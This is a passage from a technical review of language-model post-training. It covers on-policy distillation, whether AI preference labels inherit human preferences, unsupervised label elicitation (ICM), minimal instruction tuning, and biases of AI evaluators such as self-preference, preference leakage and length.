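Developers of several large open models have since adopted the method, mainly to combine specialist models into one. Lambert's examples include Zhipu AI's GLM-5, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), each teacher first learns one field from rewards designed for that field. The student then writes answers across all fields and learns from the teachers' token probabilities. According to *MOPD* (2026), which describes the same approach, the 309-billion-parameter student matched or beat the relevant teacher on most benchmarks.

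DeepSeek used to finish its models with reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation entirely replaced that stage. More than ten specialists, each trained by SFT and reinforcement learning, taught one student. The developers found that signals from single sampled tokens often made training unstable, so they compared teacher and student probabilities over the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Upstage took a similar approach with Solar Open 2. Twelve specialists taught a 250-billion-parameter student, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the reverse KL as the entire training objective.

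These recipes still use rewards, because the specialists were trained with them. For tasks that a program can't check, DeepSeek's specialists learned from a language model that graded answers against rubrics and needed only a small set of human annotations. MiMo-V2.5 also uses a reward in the final stage. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), the model's developers added an outcome score to the teacher's signal so that the teacher's ability would not limit the student's.

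A stronger teacher can produce a worse student. *MOPD* trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with a mathematics teacher derived from the same model, then replaced that teacher with the much larger Qwen3-235B. Two of the five benchmark scores fell, from 51.5 to 45.6 and from 65.3 to 51.6, while the other three hardly changed. In a variant that compared only the most probable tokens, the same two scores fell below 1. The larger model was better at mathematics, but its outputs were less like the student's. It probably assigned low probabilities to much of what the student wrote, even when the reasoning was sound.

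### Chat and instruction-following

Chat replies are usually shorter than mathematical reasoning and have no single right answer, so results from AIME may not carry over to them. In Qwen3's pipeline, different stages improved chat and mathematics. The 32-billion-parameter flagship had a final round of reinforcement learning on over 20 kinds of task, partly with a reward model trained on human preferences. Its score on Arena-Hard, a chat test judged by an AI model, rose from 89.4 to 93.8, while its AIME 2024 score fell slightly, from 81.9 to 81.4.

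The smaller Qwen3 models skipped that round and learned from the flagships by distillation, first off-policy and then on-policy. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 91.7 on Arena-Hard. That was higher than the 32-billion-parameter model scored before its final round, and two points lower than it scored afterwards. Distillation evidently passed on most of what the test measures without a separate preference stage. But the report gives no chat scores between the two phases of distillation, so most of the gain may have come from the off-policy phase, in which the student copied the teachers' answers.

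One comparison hints that training only on the teacher's answers is less effective. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained only by SFT on answers from DeepSeek-R1, scored 60.8 on Arena-Hard, against 92.3 for its teacher. That gap is far larger than the one between Qwen3-14B and its teacher. But DeepSeek used an older base model and a different set of prompts, mostly about reasoning, and either could explain much of the difference.

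Thinking Machines Lab's chat experiment tests whether the method can restore behaviour that a model has lost. The lab trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, which taught it facts but damaged its ability to follow precise instructions. It then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, on general chat prompts unrelated to the documents.

| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
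| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The last step recovered most of the lost ability without a reward or preference labels, and the student's knowledge of the documents didn't suffer. But the score before this step was only four points below the next row's, and the student was relearning an ability it once had. Learning to be a good assistant for the first time may be harder. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports that a student similarly learned from its teacher to reason more briefly, again without a task reward, and performed as well as before.

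Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab also used SFT to train Qwen3-32B on its own replies to chat prompts, and the model's IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. Geng and colleagues saw a similar loss when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on its own answers. Thinking Machines Lab's explanation is that any finite batch of samples differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first update changes the model a little. After that, the model is training on answers from an earlier version of itself. In on-policy distillation, the student keeps writing new answers and the teacher stays the same, so the errors don't build up in this way.

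Even so, within SFT it mattered which model wrote the text. When the researchers mixed chat data into the document training, replies written by the student, Qwen3-8B, preserved its chat ability better than replies from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Because the training method was the same in both cases, this result isolates the effect of the student's own writing most cleanly of all these results, although the chat data was meant to prevent forgetting, not to teach anything new.

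### Who should write the preference pairs?

In preference tuning, experiments give a less consistent answer. Two results favour pairs written by the student. For Ministral 3, DPO worked better on fresh pairs of the student's own answers than on fixed pairs, and in the rubric-based self-play experiment, putting a stronger model's answers into the pairs made the student worse. But Sharma and colleagues found that pairing a teacher's answer with a student's worked better than pairing two student answers, and in Geng and colleagues' best run, the student wrote neither answer.

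These results may be compatible. A pair is useful when its two answers differ in a way worth learning, and a weak student may rarely write such a pair. Once a student sometimes writes very good answers, as Ministral 3's student could after distillation, its own pairs contain useful differences and also match the text it will have to continue. Swamy and colleagues' gain from freshly sampled answers is consistent with this, but they added a reward model at the same time and attribute the gain more to how easy the answers are to judge than to who wrote them.

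A clean test would keep the base model, prompts, critic and number of pairs the same and change only who writes the answers. It would also have to match the quality gap within pairs, since two answers from one student are usually closer in quality than answers from two different models. Otherwise, a poor result for the student's own pairs could be due to the smaller gap between the answers rather than who wrote them.

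### What on-policy distillation implies about RLHF

When a student does as well or better with a teacher's token probabilities in place of the learned reward, it has improved without anyone ranking its answers. This counts against a strict version of the comparison explanation, but not against a weaker one, because the student still learns what to avoid. Every negative signal lowers the probability of something the student has just written, which SFT never does directly.

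Some of the improvement credited to preferences may therefore come from correcting the student on its own text. InstructGPT had a 73.4% win rate over its SFT version, but PPO gave it both a reward learned from human rankings and practice on its own answers, which SFT on the contractors' demonstrations had not. Ouyang and colleagues' comparison can't separate the two effects. The mathematics results can't settle how large the second effect was either, because InstructGPT wrote much shorter answers, which left less room for errors to accumulate.

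On-policy distillation also needs two things that RLHF can do without: a student that already writes somewhat like the teacher, and a teacher worth copying. If the student never produces a good opening step, the signal has nothing to reinforce, which is why both Qwen and Thinking Machines Lab began their mathematics training with SFT. The InstructGPT team had no teacher worth copying. It had only a reward fitted to human rankings, which described a better model than any that existed yet.

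## Do AI labels pass on human preferences at second hand?

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude supplied the labels or answers in many of these experiments, and their developers had already trained them on human preferences. A student trained on GPT-4's labels may therefore indirectly learn what OpenAI's labelers liked. If so, RLAIF would show only that a developer can reuse human labels that another company paid for, not that human labels are unnecessary. This objection applies fully to the experiments that used preference-tuned chatbots. A few other experiments used critics without preference tuning, and the students in those improved too.

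### Where the critics and teachers came from

A trained chatbot can carry a lot of information about what people prefer. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) note in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that Meta's Llama 2 chat models were trained on nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preference labels. The AlpacaFarm student, by comparison, was trained on 10,000 labelled pairs.

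| Experiment | Model that judged or taught | Human data behind that model, besides ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, harm labels without reasoning | A pretrained model | None |
| Bai and colleagues, revised answers and harm labels with reasoning | An assistant trained by RLHF | Preference labels for helpfulness, none for harm |
| Yang, Klein and colleagues | LLaMA without instruction tuning | None |
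| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 | Instruction-tuning data, no reinforcement learning |
| Dubois and colleagues | GPT-4, alone or in a panel | Demonstrations and preference labels |
| Tunstall and colleagues | GPT-3.5 as teacher, GPT-4 as critic | Demonstrations and preference labels |
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude | Demonstrations and preference labels |
| Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues | GPT-4o | Demonstrations and preference labels |
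| Geng and colleagues | Small Qwen and Llama models, with no critic | Their makers' training of them as assistants |
| Ettinger and colleagues | Several strong models, including Qwen3 32B | For Qwen3 32B, a reward model trained on human preferences |

The evidence for copying a teacher's answers is the most open to the objection that human preferences are being passed on at second hand. Every teacher in the table had some training as an assistant, and a whole answer from GPT-4 can convey much more about what people like than one of its labels can. Sharma and colleagues' advice to developers still holds, since it doesn't matter to a developer who can use GPT-4 where its habits came from. But their result can't show that a model could acquire those habits without human preference labels.

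### Critics without preference tuning

The harmlessness labels in Constitutional AI are the best early counterexample. Neither of its two critics was trained on human labels about harm, yet crowdworkers rated both resulting students more harmless than the RLHF model. The two students were similar, though the one with the preference-tuned critic seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

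Bai and colleagues also report that the pretrained critic's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated. When it gave an answer a 70% chance of being the better of a pair, it was right about 70% of the time. Training on these probabilities worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. The pretrained model could evidently judge degrees of harm without having been taught to. The students still learned helpfulness from human labels, so we can learn little from the experiment about inherited standards of helpfulness.

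The base LLaMA critic in the RLCD experiments is weaker evidence, because its labels on harm matched people's so poorly.

For helpfulness and summaries, the main evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, whose PaLM 2 critics had gone through instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning. Students trained on the critics' labels tied with those trained on human labels. Showing the critic an example of a human choice didn't improve its labels on these tasks. For summaries, the researchers tried ten examples, one at a time, and the best gave 76.1% agreement with people, the same as no example. They suggest that the critic may already have understood the task well enough.

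But instruction-tuning data also contains human choices. People decide which requests the model should answer, and they write or select the answers. A contractor who drafts three replies and submits the best has made a comparison, even though the dataset records only the winner. A model trained on thousands of polite, complete answers learns a lot about what people want. So although PaLM 2's labels didn't depend on reinforcement learning from human preferences, they may have depended on preferences the model learned from demonstrations.

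### Labels that a pretrained model gives itself

Instead of prompting a pretrained model to judge each pair, Wen and colleagues search for a whole set of labels that makes sense to it. They call the method internal coherence maximization (ICM). For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it looks for the labels with the highest value of

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus \{(x_i,y_i)\}\big) - I(D).$$

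The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labels that rank A above B and B above A. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

In one of their illustrations, the model has to label four claims as true or false:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
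4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests.

The rule against contradictions requires exactly one true claim in each of the two pairs, leaving four possible labellings. Two of them favour honesty in one pair and cheating in the other, so no single idea of harmlessness predicts all the labels. Calling claims 1 and 3 true is consistent, but it clashes with what the model has learned about the word "harmless". The best labelling therefore calls claims 2 and 4 true. If the model could predict each label with a probability of 0.9, the four log probabilities would sum to −0.42, compared with −2.77 at a probability of 0.5.

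The search starts with eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label that the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To help it escape a bad start, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on.

The researchers fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3.1 models on the resulting labels. For two tasks, they compared these models with ones trained on correct labels. For Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot answers, they compared them with models trained on one human preference label per pair.

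| Test accuracy after fine-tuning on | Correct or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels (ICM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| GSM8K (checking mathematical solutions) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Alpaca (which answer is more helpful and harmless) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

The Alpaca row bears most directly on the objection. GPT-4o's labels worked as well as human ones, and Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data in GPT-4o's training may limit its judgement of helpfulness. This is what we would expect if GPT-4o's labels passed on human preferences at second hand. But labels from a pretrained model with no preference tuning worked slightly better than both.

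Two other findings complicate this reading. GPT-4o's labels also did worse than ICM's on the mathematical task, where human preferences matter much less. And ICM's labels worked better than correct labels that had been randomly flipped to match ICM's accuracy. A model may learn more easily from labels that fit what it has already learned, and GPT-4o's labels lack that advantage.

ICM's lead over human labels is also small, about 23 of the 933 test pairs. Each test answer was the majority vote of four people, while each human training label came from one person, so ICM may have scored higher because its labels were less noisy. Still, the pretrained model must already have been able to predict fairly well what most people would choose.

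To see where ICM fails, the researchers invented an annotator who prefers whichever poem mentions the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Ordinary writing doesn't reveal this annotator's preference, so under the new-information explanation it is exactly what labels are meant to provide, although a one-sentence instruction would also have provided it.

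### An assistant trained without preference labels

Wen and colleagues then used a faster version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The researchers fitted one reward model to these labels and another to Anthropic's production-grade human labels. They then used each reward model to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

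The two assistants scored about equally on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding, where the researchers suspect the human labels were higher quality. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat.

The reward models differed more than the finished assistants did. With 5,000 pairs each, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average. On two difficult test sets, one on chat and one on mathematics, it reached 66% accuracy, while most of the others were close to chance. The human labels therefore contained information that the pretrained model couldn't supply, although this hardly showed in the finished assistants' average scores.

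This is probably the strongest result against the objection, because it replaced human labels in a commercial company's own training setup with the judgements of a model that had received no post-training. But the scores came from the reward model for Claude 4 Opus, not from people. The judging model was also pretrained for release in 2025, so its pretraining data included a great deal of text about chatbots.

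### Moral judgements

Helpfulness is partly a convention about assistants, but people argued about right and wrong long before AI assistants existed, so moral judgement is a good place to look for preferences learned from ordinary writing. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to four pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

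One test used Norm Bank, a collection of crowdworkers' judgements on claims such as that it is polite to quit a job without notice. On a sample of 2,024 claims, ICM's labels matched the crowdworkers' judgements at least 81% of the time with every model. This was more accurate than prompting the chat versions, even with many human-labelled examples, and about as accurate as fine-tuning on human labels.

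On ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios, the gains depended on the kind of moral question. On questions of everyday right and wrong, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 65% with a simple prompt to 86% with ICM, and Mistral 7B rose from 67% to 96%. On questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant, both models reached only 60%, up from 52% and 49%. The high scores may partly reflect memorization, since ETHICS has been public for years and some of its cases come from a popular Reddit forum.

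Alizadeh and colleagues also combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people, and counted how often a model failed to affirm a right for some group. Pretrained models failed in 12.0% of cases, chat models in 9.9% and ICM in 4.1%. The test probably favors ICM, because a search for labels that predict each other will tend to treat similar statements alike, which the test rewards. Some of the answers counted as failures may also be factually correct, because "people from North Korea have the right to…" can be read as a claim about North Korean law. Every model made fewer errors when the statements said "should have the right" instead, so models can evidently learn from text what people think ought to be the case as well as what is.

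At the end of the study, an assistant trained by reinforcement learning with a label-free reward model won 71.7% of its comparisons with one trained on human labels. The main text doesn't state who judged the comparisons, so this figure is weak evidence.

### The most prominent standard may be the wrong one

A pretrained model has learned many ways of sorting texts, and a method that uses no labels may find one its user doesn't want. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with political statements whose truth was unrelated to their political leaning. The paper applied several methods, including a relative of ICM that needs less compute, to Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts that asked about factual correctness. Most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. On news comments,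 methods similarly picked up toxicity rather than the other qualities the prompt asked about.

None of the methods they tried was reliable on such data. They argue that earlier tests were too easy because nothing in them stood out more than the truth. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* also warns that such methods may fail where people hold a consistent and prominent false belief.

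In preference tuning, such a method could select for length or confidence instead of helpfulness. Wen and colleagues expect people to keep writing principles and checking that the model interprets them as intended.

### How little tuning is enough?

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues argued that if pretraining supplies most of what an assistant needs, very little data should be enough to turn a pretrained model into one. They tested this by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no preference tuning. People rated the resulting model's answers as equal to or better than those of Davinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, in 65% of cases, and equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43%.

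Lin, Ravichander and colleagues did without fine-tuning in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). Their method, URIAL, puts a short instruction and three fixed examples before the user's question. In their tests, a pretrained model with this prompt could match or beat versions of the same model tuned with SFT or RLHF. They also found that pretrained and tuned models mostly choose the same tokens and differ mainly in style, such as the words that open or connect sentences.

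*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* later took the idea further by training models on answers alone, with the instructions removed. These models still followed instructions, and won more than 40% of comparisons with normally tuned models, against under 10% for untuned models. The paper suggests that a pretrained model already assigns a higher probability to a good answer to an instruction than to a good answer to a different one, but assigns a still higher probability to many other kinds of text. Training on answers would then mostly make that other text less likely.

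Other results since 2023 limit the claim. Prompting a pretrained model works much less well when the task is to judge answers. With a prompt that Anthropic had heavily optimised, Llama 3.1 70B did no better than chance at picking the preferred Alpaca answer, and it reached 68% only with ICM's search. Preference tuning also still improved Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 after far more than 1,000 demonstrations, and not only in style. A few examples seem to be enough to teach a model the manner of a 2023 assistant, but later training can still add a good deal.

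LIMA and URIAL also involve human choices. The LIMA team wrote some of the answers and took many others from forums such as Stack Exchange, where readers vote on what they find useful. Training on a thousand good answers may require no preference labels because people have already selected those answers.

### Chatbot text in recent pretraining data

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have posted its answers all over the web, where developers collect their pretraining text. The pretraining data of a "base" model from 2024 or 2025 therefore includes output from models trained with RLHF. Some developers also deliberately add instructions and answers near the end of pretraining.

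Even a tiny share of chatbot answers in the pretraining data could matter. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. If one token in 100,000 came from a chatbot's answer, and answers averaged 300 tokens, the data would have contained 500,000 answers, 500 times the number of examples LIMA was fine-tuned on. Answers scattered through a huge corpus surely have less effect than the same number in a final round of fine-tuning, but they could still teach a model what a helpful assistant's answer looks like.

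Wen and colleagues discuss a narrower worry, that the test questions were in the pretraining text. They point out that the pretrained Llama models scored close to chance with a simple prompt, and that the data used for the Claude assistant can't have been in Claude's pretraining text. These are reasonable replies about leaked answers, but they don't address the general influence of chatbot text, which doesn't depend on overlap with the test. The Alpaca prompt even asks which answer is more "helpful and harmless", a pairing that probably became common mostly through writing about AI assistants.

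The models in older experiments are less likely to have been trained on ChatGPT output. Bai and colleagues published in December 2022, so their pretrained critic can hardly have seen any in training. The original LLaMA came out only two months later.

### A cleaner test

Settling most of this question would take an experiment whose critic was trained only on text from before chatbots, with no instruction tuning, and was given a single short instruction. *Introducing talkie* presents a similar model, with 13 billion parameters and pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The model's release page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, also describes a modern twin with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation.

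Only the pretrained version of talkie would avoid modern preferences, because the chat version's training reintroduced them. Its developers first tuned the chat version on old etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias. According to their account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, they then trained it with DPO on Claude Sonnet 4.6's judgements, and after that on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6.

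A 1930 cut-off is stricter than the question requires. The critic's training text would contain nothing about wifi, although it may well include the rule against breaking into a neighbour's house. The critic may also judge harm and politeness differently from today's raters. A third model of the same size, trained on web text up to 2021, would separate the effect of chatbot text from that of everything else that has changed since 1930.

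Each of the three critics could then label the same pairs of answers, in both orders to cancel position bias. If a critic needs examples to follow the format, they should come from an unrelated task so that they reveal nothing about preferences. A separate copy of the same student model would then be trained on each set of labels. The student must not have been trained on chatbot text before, since otherwise the labels might only bring out what it had absorbed from ChatGPT. People would compare the resulting students with each other and with a student trained on human labels.

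If the student of the 2021 critic did as well as the student of the modern one, inherited preference labels would not explain why RLAIF works. If only the modern critic's student improved, the objection would be much stronger. If all three students failed, that would be weak evidence either way, because a model with 13 billion parameters may be too small. In Anthropic's experiments with a single general principle, only a much larger model handled the subtler traits.

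### Preferences in ordinary writing

The objection often conflates two claims: that an AI critic's standards come from people, and that they come from preference labels. The first is almost certainly true of every language model, because pretraining text contains vast numbers of remarks that express human preferences. Examples include a restaurant review that complains about a rude waiter and a forum reply that thanks someone for a clear explanation. People wrote these remarks for other readers, not to train a model, whereas preference labels exist only because a developer asked for them.

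*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes methods such as ICM as semi-supervised if we count pretraining as part of the process. ICM itself uses no labels, but the model learned what is coherent from its pretraining text, so the people who wrote that text in effect supplied the labels.

The elicitation explanation needs only these ordinary expressions of preference. It would be in doubt if critics without access to preference labels, direct or inherited, produced no improvement. On harm, the pretrained critic of 2022 is already evidence that such critics can produce improvement. The question is more open on helpfulness, because the evidence comes from PaLM 2, which was instruction-tuned, and from recent pretrained models that had read chatbot text.

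The new-information explanation requires the labels to contain something that ordinary writing lacks. A private taste for poems about the sun would qualify, and so might views on matters that few people wrote about before chatbots, such as whether an AI should claim an identity of its own. Ordinary writing may also misrepresent what a community wants. Coyne observes that annotators can provide evidence of a community's views either because they are good at detecting them or because they form a representative pool. The people who write most of the web are not a representative pool, so a critic that learned from them must be good at detecting the community's views. The only way to check this is to compare its judgements with the community's own.

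## Do AI evaluators favour models trained on AI output?

AI evaluators often favour models trained on AI output. One experiment compared pairs of student models, each trained to copy a different teacher, and changing which teacher acted as evaluator shifted the win rate by up to about 28 percentage points. AI evaluators also tend to favour their own text and long answers. These biases matter because nearly all the evidence that copying a teacher can equal preference tuning in chat comes from AI evaluators, as does some of the evidence that AI labels can replace human ones. The biases don't all favour the same method, so we have to work out which method they favour in each study.

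### Who scored the students

| Study | Source of the preference labels | Evaluator | Human check of the students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | A pretrained model or a helpful assistant | Crowdworkers | The main test |
| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 | Human raters | The main test |
| Dubois and colleagues | GPT-4, alone or in a panel | AI panel and crowdworkers | Yes |
| Yang, Klein and colleagues | LLaMA without instruction tuning | People and GPT-4 | Yes |
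| Cui and colleagues | GPT-4, plus some human data | GPT-4 | 266 comparisons |
| Tunstall and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | None reported |
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-4 or Claude | Same model as the critic | None reported |
| Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None reported |
| Geng and colleagues | Model size, or GPT-4o | Mostly tests with checkable answers | None reported |
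| Wen and colleagues, Claude assistant | The pretrained model | Reward model for Claude 4 Opus | None reported |

### Evaluators that prefer their own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chat model summarise news articles. Each model then chose between two unlabelled summaries, its own and one by another model or a person. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

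Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average probability of 0.7 of being better than GPT-3.5's. If GPT-3.5 applied the same standard, it would give its own summaries 0.3, and the two figures would add up to 1. The actual figures added up to more than 1 for every pair of models. A difference in quality alone can't explain this, because both models must have preferred their own summaries on at least some articles.

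Quality could still explain much of any one model's preference for its own summaries, since the researchers had no human ratings to control for it. All three models preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. That may be a bias against human writing, or the human summaries may have been worse.

The models could also recognise their own text to some extent, with GPT-4 picking it out 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference to the summary that carried their own name. Panickssery and colleagues regard this as evidence, but not proof,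 that recognition causes some of the preference.

Later studies tried to separate bias from quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model whose answers are always better than a weaker model's is right to prefer its own every time. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but were often right to. Harmful self-preference, in which an evaluator chooses its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on problems that the evaluator handled badly. Reasoning at length before giving a verdict reduced it.

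*Play Favorites* (2025) used human scores as the reference instead, and still found strong self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models also favoured other models from their own families, and controlling for length hardly changed these estimates. The bias isn't universal, since Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, but it seems to persist in newer models. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as evaluators. After adjusting for each evaluator's strictness and the quality of each model's answers, it found that evaluators were modestly more lenient towards answers from their own family.

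### Evaluators that prefer their students

In the substitution studies, the evaluator scores a student's answers rather than its own, but a student trained on GPT-4's answers may write enough like GPT-4 to benefit from the same bias. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then had the three teacher models compare the students' answers.

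Let $a$ be the share of comparisons that GPT-4o's student wins against Gemini's when GPT-4o is the evaluator, and $b$ the share it wins when Gemini is. If there are no ties, the preference leakage score works out as

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a-b}{a+b}+\frac{a-b}{2-a-b}\right).$$

With $a = 0.62$ and $b = 0.38$, the score is 24%, which is also the gap between the two win rates in percentage points. When one student is clearly better than the other, the score is somewhat larger than the gap.

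Averaged over two chat tests, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with one student model and 27.9% with the other, Qwen 2.5 14B. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero with both students. The score measures how far two evaluators disagree, so it can't show which of them is biased. Gemini may have been the only one with unusual preferences, or GPT-4o and Llama may favour similar styles.

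Li and colleagues then varied the connection between the evaluator and the training data, using GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral 7B.

| What the student learned from | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The evaluator's own answers | 23.6% |
| Answers by a model that had copied the evaluator, on the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The same, on different prompts | 22.3% |
| Answers by a closely related model | 8.9% |
| Answers by a more distant model in the same family | 2.8% |
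| The evaluator's preference labels, through DPO | 5.2% |
| Four of the evaluator's answers, as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

An evaluator's preference for models trained on its output is almost as strong when the student learns from an intermediate model that was itself trained on that output, so a developer can't avoid the preference just by putting another model in between. Mixing in other data reduced the preference only in proportion to the share of the evaluator's text that it replaced.

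Unlike self-preference, this bias doesn't seem to require recognition. The evaluators did about as well as guessing when asked to identify their own students' answers. The answers still carried traces of their teachers, since a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. Some of those traces were in style and formatting. In a rerun with Gemini 2.0, another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, and the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. The score for Llama and Gemini fell less, from 18.8% to about 14.5% with either change.

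One test in the same study compared GPT-4's judgments with existing human judgments of pairs of answers. One answer in each pair came from a student related to GPT-4. GPT-4's rate of mistakes in favour of that student was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of mistakes against it. Asking GPT-4 to reason first reduced the gap only to 15.6 points, while adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3. No unrelated evaluator judged these pairs, so part of the original gap may come from preferences that AI evaluators share, such as favouring longer answers.

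### Evaluators that reward length

The experiments in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) show how much of an apparent gain length can account for. The researchers trained Llama 7B with PPO on three kinds of preference data: human labels on long answers to questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and pairs that a model had generated by prompting (RLCD). They then repeated the training without any preference labels. The new reward depended only on how close an answer came to a target length $L$:

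$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

A panel of AI evaluators from AlpacaFarm compared the results with the SFT model's answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over SFT, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |
| Share of the learned reward's increase not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

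For the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, almost all of the increase in reward came from answers getting longer, from 100 tokens to 230.

The third row suggests that the evaluators weren't judging by length alone. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while answers from the student trained on the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. The researchers suspect that the penalty for moving away from the SFT model made the student lengthen its answers with more descriptive text instead of repetition.

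This is itself a drastic substitution experiment, because the researchers supplied only a target length. A tie between human and AI labels in a test like this could therefore mean only that training on either set made the student write more. The experiment also fits the elicitation explanation, since the student must already have been able to produce the added material.

Developers now often correct for length, and many use the method introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it as similar to the length correction by Lee and colleagues, except that its regression also accounts for the instruction and the model. The method raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by public vote, from 0.93 to 0.98.

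AlpacaEval's length correction can fail for a model that writes almost only long answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) explains that the regression needs both short and long answers from each model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether it has them. Without both, the corrected score is a guess about answers the model rarely writes.

### Which result does the bias favour?

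When the critic is also the evaluator, the evaluation is biased towards RLAIF over SFT. AlpacaFarm gives the best measure of how large this bias can be. PPO on the noisy panel's labels gained about ten points when the panel judged it and none when crowdworkers did. The effect isn't always large, since GPT-4's win rate for the tuned student in the UltraFeedback experiment was only three points above the human evaluators'. Zephyr's high scores are open to the same bias, and there are no human ratings to show how much it raised them.

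The study by Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues is less exposed to this bias because GPT-4o produced the AI labels and Claude scored the students. If the two models share some preferences, that should have raised the scores of the students trained on AI labels. Those students still scored slightly lower than the ones trained on human labels, so the bias can't explain the gap.

The success of SFT on GPT-4's answers in the study by Sharma and colleagues is the hardest result to interpret, because GPT-4 was the evaluator and had also helped train both students. The rival student was trained on GPT-3.5's answers and then on labels from GPT-4 as critic, which should have favoured it in the evaluation. But the SFT student was trained on GPT-4's own answers. The leakage scores suggest that copying an evaluator's answers matters more than training on its labels (23.6% against 5.2%).

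For Mistral 7B, the SFT student led by about six points. If the true win rate in the leakage experiment is halfway between the two evaluators' figures, each evaluator shifted it by up to 12 points, more than enough to produce that lead. The real effect was probably smaller, because the rival student had copied GPT-3.5, a relative of GPT-4, and GPT-4 may have favoured it somewhat too. AlpacaFarm's ten points also show that training on an evaluator's labels can inflate scores more than 5.2% suggests, so the net bias could favour either student. Repeating the experiment with Claude in all three roles doesn't resolve this, because Claude then favours its own student in the same way. Having Claude score the GPT-4 students and GPT-4 score the Claude students would be much more informative.

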